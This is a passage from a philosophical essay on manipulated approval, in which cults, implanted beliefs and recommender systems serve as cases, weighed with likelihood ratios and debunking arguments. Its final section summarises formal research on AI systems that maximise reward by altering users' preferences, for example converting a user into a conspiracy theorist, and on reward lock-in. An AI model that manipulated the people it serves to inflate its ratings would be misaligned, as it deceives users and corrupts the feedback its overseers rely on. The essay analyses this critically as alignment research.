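Even for adults, the requirement doesn't separate fitting from unfitting attitudes. Jim deserves help, so the Huck who heard only the chant is right to favour helping him. Kelters also allows that a good method can have bad results. Someone who wants to hate a certain race might watch nothing but true news stories that show its members in a bad light. Kelters suggests that this influence could be of the right kind even though it makes the viewer more racist. The viewer's hatred would still be unfitting.

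The teacher's aim probably doesn't determine whether the pupils' approval is fitting. Mrs Hale may want her pupils to judge for themselves one day, while Mr Voss wants obedience. But he might instead sincerely hope that the children will come to see the General's greatness for themselves, and she might only want them to be quiet at snack time. Vokey (2004), in *Indoctrination Reloaded*, discusses a related proposal by Duck-Joo Kwak, who finds the authority to teach morals in the teacher's own authenticity. If sincerity is enough for authenticity, Mr Voss could be authentic. That would affect what we think of him, but it wouldn't make the General any more lovable.

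The remaining candidate is how open the pupils are to reasons afterwards. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers defend a forward-looking account of authenticity, which they apply to both education and indoctrination. Cuypers's version, as Abdullayeva presents it, sets three conditions on a child's first set of values:

1. It includes whatever the child will need in order to be morally responsible as an adult.
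2. It includes nothing that would undermine that responsibility.
3. The child acquired it by means that don't undermine that responsibility either.

This suits small children, because it doesn't depend on whether they agreed to anything or could have refused. Abdullayeva illustrates the second condition with a boy whose upbringing has made him so devoted to doing right that he never considers whether anything else matters. On Cuypers's view, she says, he wouldn't be responsible for his good deeds. She objects that responsibility in this sense requires moral knowledge, so an education aimed at it pushes children towards a moral life, though an autonomous person might prefer to live for art or money. She would rather protect what Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future, which adults respect by keeping key options open until the child is grown up and can choose among them.

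Of the four tests, openness distinguishes the two classrooms best. Mrs Hale's pupils will be able to ask whether everything ought to be shared, while Mr Voss's, if he succeeds, will be unable to consider that the General might be a tyrant. But openness doesn't determine whether an attitude is fitting. The boy who can think only of doing right may admire all the right people. One of Mrs Hale's pupils may think it over at fifteen, decide that only fools are generous, and feel a contempt for generous people that is unfitting despite his open mind.

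Openness does affect which attitudes a person will have later. Suppose Mr Voss's colleague taught sharing so thoroughly that none of the children can ever question it. At eighteen, one of them sees someone at a party lend a car to a friend who has been drinking, and approves because lending is a kind of sharing. A former pupil of Mrs Hale's, also there, is appalled. Both approved of sharing at five, and their approval was equally fitting. They differ now because only Mrs Hale's pupil can notice when sharing is a bad idea.

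### Trying to love what you don't yet love

Older students can take part in changing their own values. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls one way of doing this "aspiration" and contrasts it with "self-cultivation", in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. Callard's decision to give up vegetarianism was self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and refusing her Hungarian relatives' food made her a bad guest.

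Entering a doctoral programme in classics was different. If someone had asked what she hoped to get out of it, she thinks she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. Gradually she began to see what was valuable about the work. She was trying to acquire a value, and she couldn't fully grasp it until she had made some progress.

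Callard calls the reasons that move an aspirant "proleptic" and says they rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel had reasons like these when he suspected that he was missing something in jazz. As far as we know, Elsa had no such reasons, and the cult's drugs would have worked without them.

Callard holds that valuing a thing involves believing that it is good, having feelings about it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and regarding all of this as warranted. Elsa could meet every one of these conditions. But she is not the author of the change in her, because on Callard's view a change is your own work only if you make it in response to what you take to be reasons for being in the changed condition.

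This doesn't seem to be the difference between fitting and unfitting love. Aspirants come to love things that merit it, but only because Callard limits her discussion to changes for the better. She argues elsewhere that the distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. Someone might suspect that there is something wonderful about the hum of refrigerators, study it for months, and finally feel that he is beginning to see its value. His efforts may be exactly like Daniel's, but if the hum is worthless, he hasn't made progress. We therefore have to know whether the hum is valuable before we can know whether he has made progress.

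We also can't get all our values through aspiration. Callard's main examples are undergraduates, who arrive at university already caring about many things. The three-year-old with the digger isn't yet aspiring to be generous.

### Steering and stopping

Ammann's criterion, unlike Callard's account, applies whether or not a change in values is for the better. The criterion is how far a person determined the change herself, and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann calls changes that meet this standard "legitimate", a term she takes from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions.

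She says she is judging how a change came about, not whether the result is good. One of her reasons is that a change in values also changes the standards by which the person judges, so it is unclear which standards we should use for the result. This makes it hard for Elsa to tell whether the cult improved her taste. But jazz may still have merit, which Elsa could judge rightly or wrongly by either set of standards.

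Daniel's change is legitimate because he began it freely and could have given up at any point. Elsa's isn't, even if she chose to go to the first meetings, because the cult then used techniques that undermined her ability to direct how she changed. Finley's case falls between the two. The site showed Finley the videos for commercial reasons and may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but it didn't coerce anyone. Ammann takes this to show that legitimacy can't depend on self-determination alone.

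Ammann also calls her account provisional and hopes to test it on parenting and education, where it will have trouble. The three-year-old didn't choose her lessons in sharing and couldn't have stopped them, so on a strict reading of the account they were illegitimate. Ammann could say instead that the child only needs to be able to change course when she is older. That would be much more plausible, but it would turn the criterion into a test of later openness, like Feinberg's.

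One commenter on her post also objected that cults are bad at keeping members, and that we all take on the values of each new social group, at first by pretending and then sincerely. Cults may well be less effective than Elsa's story suggests, but she could be one of the few members they keep. The point about groups is more serious, because nobody decides to start finding their new colleagues' jokes funny, and it would be odd to call the result illegitimate.

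The same reader tried to draw the line at interference with the brain, but saw that this would rule out antidepressants. Requiring consent doesn't solve the problem either. In the reader's example, you get a million dollars for taking a pill that makes you one per cent more like a mass murderer and more likely to take the next pill, so someone could freely choose every pill and end up approving of murder.

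Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. You might endorse such a change now and again later, when you knew more, even though you couldn't have corrected course in between. Ammann found this appealing, but doubted that there is a single better-informed future self to consult. She accepted that her criterion excludes some good changes, and gave the example of a button that would magically turn everyone against war. She would rather lose those benefits than risk what people might do without the criterion.

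This may be wise, particularly for the AI systems that Ammann is worried about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she says such systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. But suppose somebody presses the button, and people who used to cheer for wars now hate them, without having been asked first. Their hatred of war is fitting, like Victor's admiration for kindness, whatever complaint they have against the person who pressed the button.

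So only the content test determines whether approval is fitting, and it isn't a test of origin. The other tests concern how well the teacher treated the learner, or how well the learner will respond to merit in the future. Those later responses can differ greatly. Suppose a famous jazz band releases a lazy, boring record. Daniel, who learned to love jazz by listening for what was good in it, will probably be bored. If the cult taught Elsa to love anything with the word "jazz" on the cover, she will love this record too, and her love will be unfitting. Finley's reaction will depend on whether the videos explained the music or only created excitement about it. If the cult had accidentally given Elsa a better ear than Daniel's, she would respond to new records more fittingly than he does.

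## Produced approval as evidence of value

Suppose you have never heard jazz and are deciding whether to go to a jazz club. Daniel tells you he loves jazz, which gives you some reason to go. Elsa tells you she loves it too, but you know the cult made her love it. On the object view, her love is just as fitting as his. Yet it gives you much less reason to go, because the cult would have made her love jazz even if jazz were dreadful.

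A manipulated origin can defeat approval as evidence of its object's value, even if the approval is just as fitting. This is probably the best case for thinking that such an origin matters.

### How much one person's approval shows

To work out how strongly approval supports the claim that something is valuable, we can compare how likely the approval would be if the thing were valuable with how likely it would be if the thing were not. Statisticians call the result the likelihood ratio:

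P(approval | valuable) / P(approval | not valuable)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". Multiplying the odds you started with by this ratio gives the odds you should end up with. Approval is informative only if the ratio is greater than one.

Suppose you think a record is as likely to be good as bad before hearing from anyone. The table uses invented figures to show what you should think after learning that one person loves it.

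| Who loves the record | Chance of loving a good record | Chance of loving a bad record | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the record is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary listener | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| A member of a cult that instils love of almost anything it plays | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A follower of a leader who mostly instils love of good records | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A customer of a company that mostly hypes bad records | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.25 |

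An ordinary listener's love for a record raises your confidence that it is good from 0.5 to 0.8, but a cult member's love leaves it at 0.5. Cult members love more records than ordinary listeners do, and perhaps more passionately, but neither fact helps anyone choose a record.

Learning about the cult should cancel whatever you had inferred from a member's love of the record, and return your probability that the record is good to 0.5. That probability shouldn't go any lower, because the cult's members love bad records no more often than good ones.

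Often you can't tell whether somebody has produced a person's approval. Imagine 400 people who each hear a different record. Half are ordinary listeners and half belong to the cult, and half of the records in each group are good. Of the 100 ordinary listeners who hear a good record, 80 love it, and of the 100 who hear a bad one, 20 love it. In the cult, 95 out of 100 love their record whether it is good or bad. If all you know about someone is that they love their record, the chance that it is good is 175 in 290, or about 0.60.

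Cult members love records so readily that they supply 190 of the 290 approvals, although they are only half of the people. The answer would be 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, only if half of the *approvals* came from the cult.

In this example, a lack of enthusiasm is almost as informative as it would be without the cult. Of the 110 people who don't love their record, 100 are ordinary listeners. Only 25 of the 110 heard a good record, so the chance that an unloved record is good is about 0.23, compared with 0.2 if there were no cult. When someone has manufactured much of a crowd's enthusiasm, the people who were not impressed are worth asking.

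### Producers who choose what people love

The leader in the third row has a good ear, so he picks mostly good records and then drugs his followers into loving them. A follower's love for a record is nearly as good a guide to its quality as an ordinary listener's, but only because of how the leader chose. You would learn just as much about the records from a list of his choices.

The number of followers therefore makes little difference. Suppose that all of them love whatever the leader chooses and nothing else, and that he chooses 90 per cent of good records and 30 per cent of bad ones. If ten thousand followers love the same record, the chance that it is good is 0.75, the same as if one follower loved it. But if two ordinary listeners judge the record separately and both love it, you can multiply their ratios of four to get sixteen, which raises the chance that the record is good to about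 0.94. The approval of Daniel and his friend is probably slightly weaker evidence than that of two separate listeners, because the friend's enthusiasm influenced Daniel.

Whether Elsa's love of jazz is evidence of the music's value depends on why her cult venerates it. If the founder drew the word "jazz" out of a hat, Elsa's love is no evidence of the music's value. But if the founder was a pianist who had spent thirty years comparing kinds of music, Elsa's love reflects the founder's judgement, and is informative in the same way as admiration for Jill that rests on the word of reliable Jane.

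The company in the last row spends its money hyping records that won't sell on their merits, so a customer's love of a record is evidence against the record's value. But the company will occasionally hype a good record by mistake, and a customer's love of that record may be fitting.

How strongly Finley's love of the music suggests that it is good depends on how the video site selects what to show. If the site promotes whatever keeps people watching, Finley's love is evidence of quality only to the extent that good music keeps people watching more than bad music does. The same reasoning applies to the ratings users give AI systems.

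### The genetic fallacy

A debunking argument uses the cause of a judgement to undermine its authority. Critics often complain that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of assessing a claim by its origin. For example, Boudry's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) notes that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and that Hitler hated smoking and gave his own money to research on its dangers. This history is obviously a bad reason to oppose smoking bans. Boudry explains that we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

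Jong and Visala state the complaint more formally in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*. At first sight, they say, debunking arguments against religious belief confuse how people came to hold a belief (the context of discovery) with what supports it (the context of justification).

The complaint is fair if the debunker concludes that jazz is bad because a cult promotes it. But a debunker can draw the weaker conclusion that Elsa's love no longer supports the claim that jazz is good. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it. Philosophers call such a discovery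 an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without giving any reason to think the belief false.

The smoking case is different because our belief that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on Hitler's opinion. If Daniel and a dozen other careful listeners also love jazz, their love still counts as evidence after we discount Elsa's.

Learning about an origin can also strengthen a judgement. Silva (2016) points out that you might learn that a fact caused you to believe it, which would typically give you more justification for the belief. Similarly, we might trust Daniel's love of a record more after learning that he had heard it without knowing who was playing. If a good origin can count in favour of a judgement, it would be strange to call it a fallacy to count a bad origin against one.

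Debunking is easy to abuse, however. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that we often reject what other people tell us by attributing biases to them. Someone who hates jazz might decide that everyone who loves it must have been influenced by fashion or a clever recommender. To justify discounting their love, he needs evidence, beyond their disagreement with him, that they would probably have loved jazz even if it were bad.

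### What Elsa should think

Discounting your own approval is different from discounting somebody else's. When Elsa listens to jazz, the music seems wonderful to her. She doesn't infer that it is good from her love of it. If she then reads the cult's files, should she become less confident that it is good?

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold just because of what words mean (such as "bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which don't. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

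For such cases, Ronald Dworkin advised treating a fortunate upbringing as luck. If Cohen has good arguments for the distinction, the fact that he encountered them at Oxford doesn't make them any worse. Elsa could likewise say that jazz is wonderful and that she was lucky to join a cult that loved it.

Vavova tests this reply with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the subjects, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues led them to. They can't tell you which group you were in. It would be absurd to answer that pet therapy plainly works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the group that saw no cues.

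Vavova puts your chance of having seen the cues at 50 per cent, but it is probably higher, for the same reason that the cult supplied more than half of the approvals. If the data convinced only half of the people who saw no cues, then two-thirds of those who left convinced had seen the cues.

Vavova proposes the Good Independent Reason Principle, which requires you to revise your confidence in a judgement, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think it mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the judgement itself or on your arguments and evidence for it. Elsa therefore can't use the beauty of the music to show that the cult improved her taste. She knows that a group used drugs on her to produce a particular verdict. Unless she has independent reason to think the group chose that verdict well, she should be less sure that jazz is good.

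Cohen had regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, so he had no independent reason to think that the mistake lay at Harvard. If he had known that the leading professor at Harvard was mesmerising and the one at Oxford was a bore, he could reasonably have suspected that the Harvard students, rather than the Oxford students, had been swayed by their teacher. Similarly, Finley might be reassured to learn that musicians, not the site's advertisers, had picked the videos.

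A stricter principle would require you to revise any belief unless you have independent reason to think you are reliable. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, objects that this leads to a very general scepticism, since you can't establish that your reasoning is reliable without using it. The weaker principle avoids this because it applies only when there is some evidence of a mistake. Elsa has such evidence, but Daniel knows only that someone could have drugged him too.

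White also argues that worries about origins get whatever force they have from disagreement, so Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard reject his view. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring, which seems right. In the world where a chemical has made everyone love the hum of refrigerators, nobody disagrees with the connoisseurs, but a document describing the chemical should still worry them.

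None of this shows that Elsa should stop loving jazz. She has become less sure that her love is fitting, but she hasn't learned that it is unfitting. She might reasonably keep enjoying her records while hesitating to recommend them to you.

### Causes that nobody designed

The argument doesn't require a designer, although the pill and the cult both had one. If Elsa had come to love jazz after a blow to the head, her love would be no better evidence of the music's merit than if a cult had drugged her. The argument depends on whether the cause would have produced her love regardless of that merit.

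Evolution may be a cause of this kind. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection has had an enormous indirect influence on what people value. We think we have special obligations to our children, that we should help those who help us, and that altruism deserves admiration. Creatures with these tendencies left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing children who were not their own.

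Street uses this to challenge realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these independent truths about value. If the realist says there is no relation, Street argues, then relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, where we would arrive only by luck.

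The other option is to say that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise what was really valuable. Street thinks there is a simpler and clearer explanation. Thinking that you should help your children gets you to help them, which spreads your genes whether or not the thought is true. In this respect it is like the reflex that pulls your hand from a hot stove. On this explanation, people would love their children whether or not children merited love, so the likelihood ratio is one.

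It is hard to imagine a world just like ours except that children don't merit love, so we can't count how often people in such worlds love their children. We have to read the probabilities in the ratio as the confidence that someone who hasn't yet decided what merits love should have. The same is true of a record, since its merit couldn't change while its notes stayed the same.

Street rejects the natural reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. She argues that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, the values we rely on are contaminated too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that moral reflection is autonomous enough to save moral knowledge from the debunking argument.

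Elsa is better off in this respect, because the cult changed only one of her tastes. She can still test that taste against her love of string quartets and the opinions of friends who never met the cult.

Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all values in a domain such as morality. Some philosophers have used local arguments against the desire for retribution, or against giving special weight to one's own interests. Local arguments are easier to accept because they leave other values intact. A global argument may require us to give up so many of our beliefs about value that rejecting the argument is more reasonable. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, warns against combining the two kinds, because anyone who accepts a global argument can't also use a local one to show that some moral views are better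 than others.

Kahane also notes that these arguments presuppose that value is objective. Dale and Saad use etiquette to illustrate why. Nobody worries that our beliefs about table manners fail to track the truth, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. If we had evolved to admire slurping, slurping would be polite. Street recommends a similar view of value in general, as a way to escape the dilemma and not as a form of scepticism.

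If the judges' responses settle what is valuable, the connoisseurs' conditioned love of the hum is excellent evidence that the hum is valuable. The debunking argument applies in full only if value doesn't depend on the judges' responses.

Dale and Saad mainly ask which values people should give AI systems. Many proposals would have AI systems serve human preferences. If evolution shaped those preferences without regard to what is valuable, a system that served them would inherit their mistakes. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose evidence misleadingly suggests that a sweeping debunking argument succeeds. Her values are in fact correct, but it still seems wrong for her to build them into the system. She could instead tell the system to follow whatever the true moral theory is, but her judgement that this is a good instruction would be open to the same doubt.

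If evolution partly explains why we are so sure that kindness is admirable, we might have to be less confident that Victor's implanted admiration for it is fitting.

### Fitting by luck

Elsa's love may fit jazz only by luck, because the cult happened to choose something good, whereas Daniel's love is well based.

Every attitude has causes, but only some of those causes are also the person's reasons for it. White believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also his reason for it. If a hypnotist had caused the belief instead, White would have no reason for it.

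Love can be well based even when it has an outside cause. A friend got Daniel to listen, but Daniel loves the way a drummer holds back before a chorus. If Elsa's cult had locked her in a room with a stack of records and a patient teacher, it would have wronged her, but she might have come out loving jazz for its merits.

Well-based approval tends to be informative, because someone who loves a record for its merits would often love it less if it lacked them. Daniel would probably have given up after a few weeks if the music had been as dull as he first thought. There are exceptions, such as an enthusiast who hears the real merits of good records but also imagines merits in bad ones.

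Approval can also be informative without being well based. Suppose surgeons secretly put a device in Elsa's head that analyses the sound of each record and makes her love it if and only if it is good. She has no idea why she loves the records she does. Her love is fitting each time and is better evidence of a record's quality than Daniel's is, but it doesn't rest on anything she has noticed in the music.

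### Implanted beliefs

The device resembles a well-known example about knowledge, which Keith Lehrer published in 1990. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. It makes him believe that the temperature is whatever it measures. He doesn't know about the implant and never checks a thermometer. One day he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Most philosophers think he doesn't know this, even though his belief comes from a reliable source.

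Lehrer thought that Truetemp lacked a further belief about why his temperature beliefs are reliable. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, replies that the surgeon could implant that belief too. A more elaborate device could give Truetemp a reason for thinking that it is 104 degrees and compel him to base his belief on it. Carter thinks Truetemp still wouldn't know the temperature, because beliefs that the device compels can't turn another compelled belief into knowledge. Carter also thinks it wouldn't help if the device integrated the new disposition with the rest of Truetemp's mind.

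Carter concludes that knowledge requires a belief to be autonomous, and explains autonomy by adapting Mele's historical condition. Roughly, a belief is not autonomous if it was formed in a way that bypassed the person's cognitive competences and she can't easily give it up as a result. In Carter's version of the story of Ann and Beth, both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read this in a book, but scientists brainwashed Beth until her beliefs about Roman history matched Ann's. Carter holds that only Ann knows who the scribe was.

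If Carter is right, Elsa might not know that jazz is good, even if the cult gave her a full set of reasons for loving it. She could correctly say that jazz is inventive and that its best players listen closely to each other, but the cult would have compelled her to find these reasons convincing. Beth lacks knowledge, but her belief is as true as Ann's, and Carter allows that it may be equally justified. So the comparison doesn't support the idea that Elsa's love is unfitting, at least if fittingness is like truth.

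Carter's condition may also be too strict. Carter extends it to beliefs that arrive before a person has any relevant competences to bypass, so that it covers devices that surgeons implant in infants. Suppose that all babies are born with an unshakeable belief that objects still exist when nobody is looking at them. The extended condition implies that none of us would know this. It seems more plausible that we do, perhaps because we have since had plenty of chances to see that it is true.

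Consent matters less for evidence than for responsibility. If you choose to take a drug and then crash your car, you may be to blame, whereas you wouldn't be if someone had forced the drug on you. But Carter points out that Truetemp doesn't gain knowledge of the temperature just by paying for the operation himself. Similarly, if Elsa had begged the cult to make her love jazz, her love would be no better as evidence that jazz is good, because the drugs would still have worked whether or not it was.

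### Listening with an implanted love

Carter describes a version of the Truetemp story in which Truetemp can easily give up the belief produced by the device. He examines the belief without any compulsion, discovers that the device is reliable, and decides to keep the belief. It is no longer clear that he lacks knowledge, although the belief began in the same way as before.

Careful listening after she leaves the cult might improve Elsa's love in a similar way. But she would be listening as someone who already loves jazz. In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Susanna Siegel argues that an earlier state of mind can shape an experience in a way that makes it a weaker reason for belief. In one of her examples, a woman believes without good reason that her friend Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her belief makes his face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation that he is.

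Some philosophers would reply that she is still justified, because his face looks angry to her and she has no idea why. That may be a good defence of her, but the way his face looks to her still isn't good evidence of his mood, because it would have looked angry to her whether or not he was angry.

Elsa's reasoning could be circular in the same way. If the implanted love makes every solo sound inspired, then how inspired the solos sound can't show that the love is deserved. But the love could also keep her listening long enough to notice a change of key that she would otherwise have missed. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something helped him in the same way. Elsa may find it hard to tell whether she is discovering the music's merits or imagining them.

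One way to find out is to see whether she can be disappointed. Suppose people who leave the cult keep listening for six months, and they still love 90 per cent of the good records they had loved but only 25 per cent of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio for a love that has lasted is then 0.9 divided by 0.25, or 3.6. Starting from even odds, the chance that such a record is good is about 0.78, almost as high as if an ordinary listener loved it. But if their love biases how they hear the records, so that they still love 90 per cent of the bad ones too, the ratio remains one, however attentively they believe they have listened.

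If Elsa's love survived this kind of test, that would also suggest it has become well based. For that, her love has to depend at least partly on what she hears. Being able to list a record's merits now isn't enough, because she might love it just as much if it lacked them. A friend could help her check by playing her two recordings of the same tune, one inspired and one lazy, without telling her which is which.

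## Formal models of AI that changes the preferences it serves

A recommender system learns what Finley likes from what Finley watches, and the videos it shows can change what Finley likes. Engineers usually train such a system to maximize a score meant to reflect how well it serves its user. But by changing Finley's preferences, the system can also change the score Finley gives it. Its designers therefore have to choose whether to judge it by the preferences Finley had at the start, has now, or will have in the end.

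Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice by extending the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making one decision after another. The ordinary version has four parts:

- states, which are the ways the world might be
- actions, which the AI can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once the AI has acted
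- a reward function, which gives every step a number

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The horizon is the number of steps in that total.

The reward function never changes in the ordinary version. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, for which they use the letter θ. A cognitive state covers everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition rule becomes

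T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process specifies the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person moves to cognitive state θ′, given that the world was in s, the person was in θ, and the AI took action a. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′).

In this model, Elsa before the cult and Elsa after it are two evaluators. Both can score the same evening of jazz, regardless of which of them experiences it. The scores are what a good method of learning from people's feedback would produce, so they summarise expressed approval and may not match what jazz merits.

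### Converting Bob

The main example is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it shows him some, and his ordinary self if it does nothing. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
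| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If the AI does nothing for H steps, the total is 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, ordinary Bob scores the first step at −100 and converted Bob scores the rest at +100 each, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step. So at any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

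Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time score outcomes in roughly this way, because a click reflects what the user wants when they click. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two evaluators in which conversion is permanent. If the converted person's long-run average score is higher than any average the AI could get without converting them, then converting them is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

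A defender of this scoring could say that Bob's numbers must be wrong, because if ordinary Bob hated the idea of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first step far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make sure he stays converted, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. This seems right. Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other, and the model gives no basis for assuming that.

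Another of their examples shows the problem with adding up scores even more clearly. An ordinary person gives the AI 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, they give it 25 and 20. The person prefers the AI to do nothing both before and after being influenced. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI does best by turning the person into someone who scores everything higher.

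Shortening the planning horizon protects Bob, but it doesn't help in general. A system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, because it counts the click but not the user's later disappointment. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, changing the person is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

### Keeping the preferences Bob started with

A designer might instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. Ordinary Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to conspiracy theories, so the AI leaves him alone.

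But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered his ordinary views and wanted to be left alone, the best policy would be to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

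*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes a related criticism of personal assistants that aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer from a user, since values also change through cultural drift and between generations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a Bayesian model of a similar process that could occur in a whole population. Language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. People may eventually converge on false beliefs as a result. The paper also reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

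Lock-in is not by itself a fault of fit, since Victor's admiration for kindness was fitting even though he couldn't shed it.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. If policies are scored by his initial ambition, the best one is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he scores every further step at −10 once he is a poet.

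### The same numbers in another story

Most people will probably want the AI to side with ordinary Bob. Carroll and colleagues then tell a second story with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. Once she is energised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge +100.

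In Diana's case, Carroll and colleagues find it tempting to side with the Diana that the AI would create. They offer this as an intuition, which they did not test on readers, and add that nudging her might be paternalistic. But if you think the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no general scoring rule can give you both verdicts, because such a rule uses only the numbers and the transitions, which are identical in both cases.

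The stories differ in two ways. Exercise is probably good for Diana, whereas we assume that the conspiracy theories are false. A nudge also sounds more innocent than a stream of propaganda. We can separate these differences by changing the stories. Suppose Bob's water company really has been hiding lead in the pipes, and the AI shows him the leaked test results. He would rather not have known, but now he wants to hear everything about it. And suppose Diana's trainer gets her to exercise by forging a letter from her doctor.

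We can keep the same numbers for these versions too. Bob's new alarm is fitting and well based. Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise may be fitting, but it has a manipulated origin. So the model represents the change in preferences, but not whether the new preferences fit their objects or came about acceptably.

Carroll and colleagues do account for one fact about a preference's origin, which is whether the AI influenced it. They say that an AI influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. But both the test results and the forged letter count as influence in this sense.

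One reply is to add the missing facts to the model. Carroll and colleagues grant that the example depends partly on leaving things out, but doubt that designers could get everything relevant from people in practice. Fittingness raises a further difficulty. If we ask Bob whether the theories deserve his attention, we have to ask him either before or after his preferences change, and we would expect his answer to reflect the preferences he has at the time.

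*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar point from the practical side. It asks which judgements an AI should follow when people's moral preferences change, and concludes that we need to understand how the change came about. If someone works out a view while making a series of decisions, there is more reason to count their later decisions than if they are merely inconsistent. This reason concerns how the view arose, and even a carefully worked-out view can be wrong about its object.

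### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts and find that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob at any horizon above two |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob at any horizon |
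| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in whatever they started with |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been by then without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait |
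| Privileged reward | One evaluator whom the designer picks as correct | The designer has to know which one to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluator the person could become, each with a veto | Often only doing nothing passes |

Final reward is appealing because people tend to judge better in hindsight. But even with a single step, converting Bob earns +100 from the Bob who results, while leaving him alone earns +10, and his earlier objections don't count. Hyun raised the same problem about Elsa's gladness that she loves jazz, but here it is built into the system's goal. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it.

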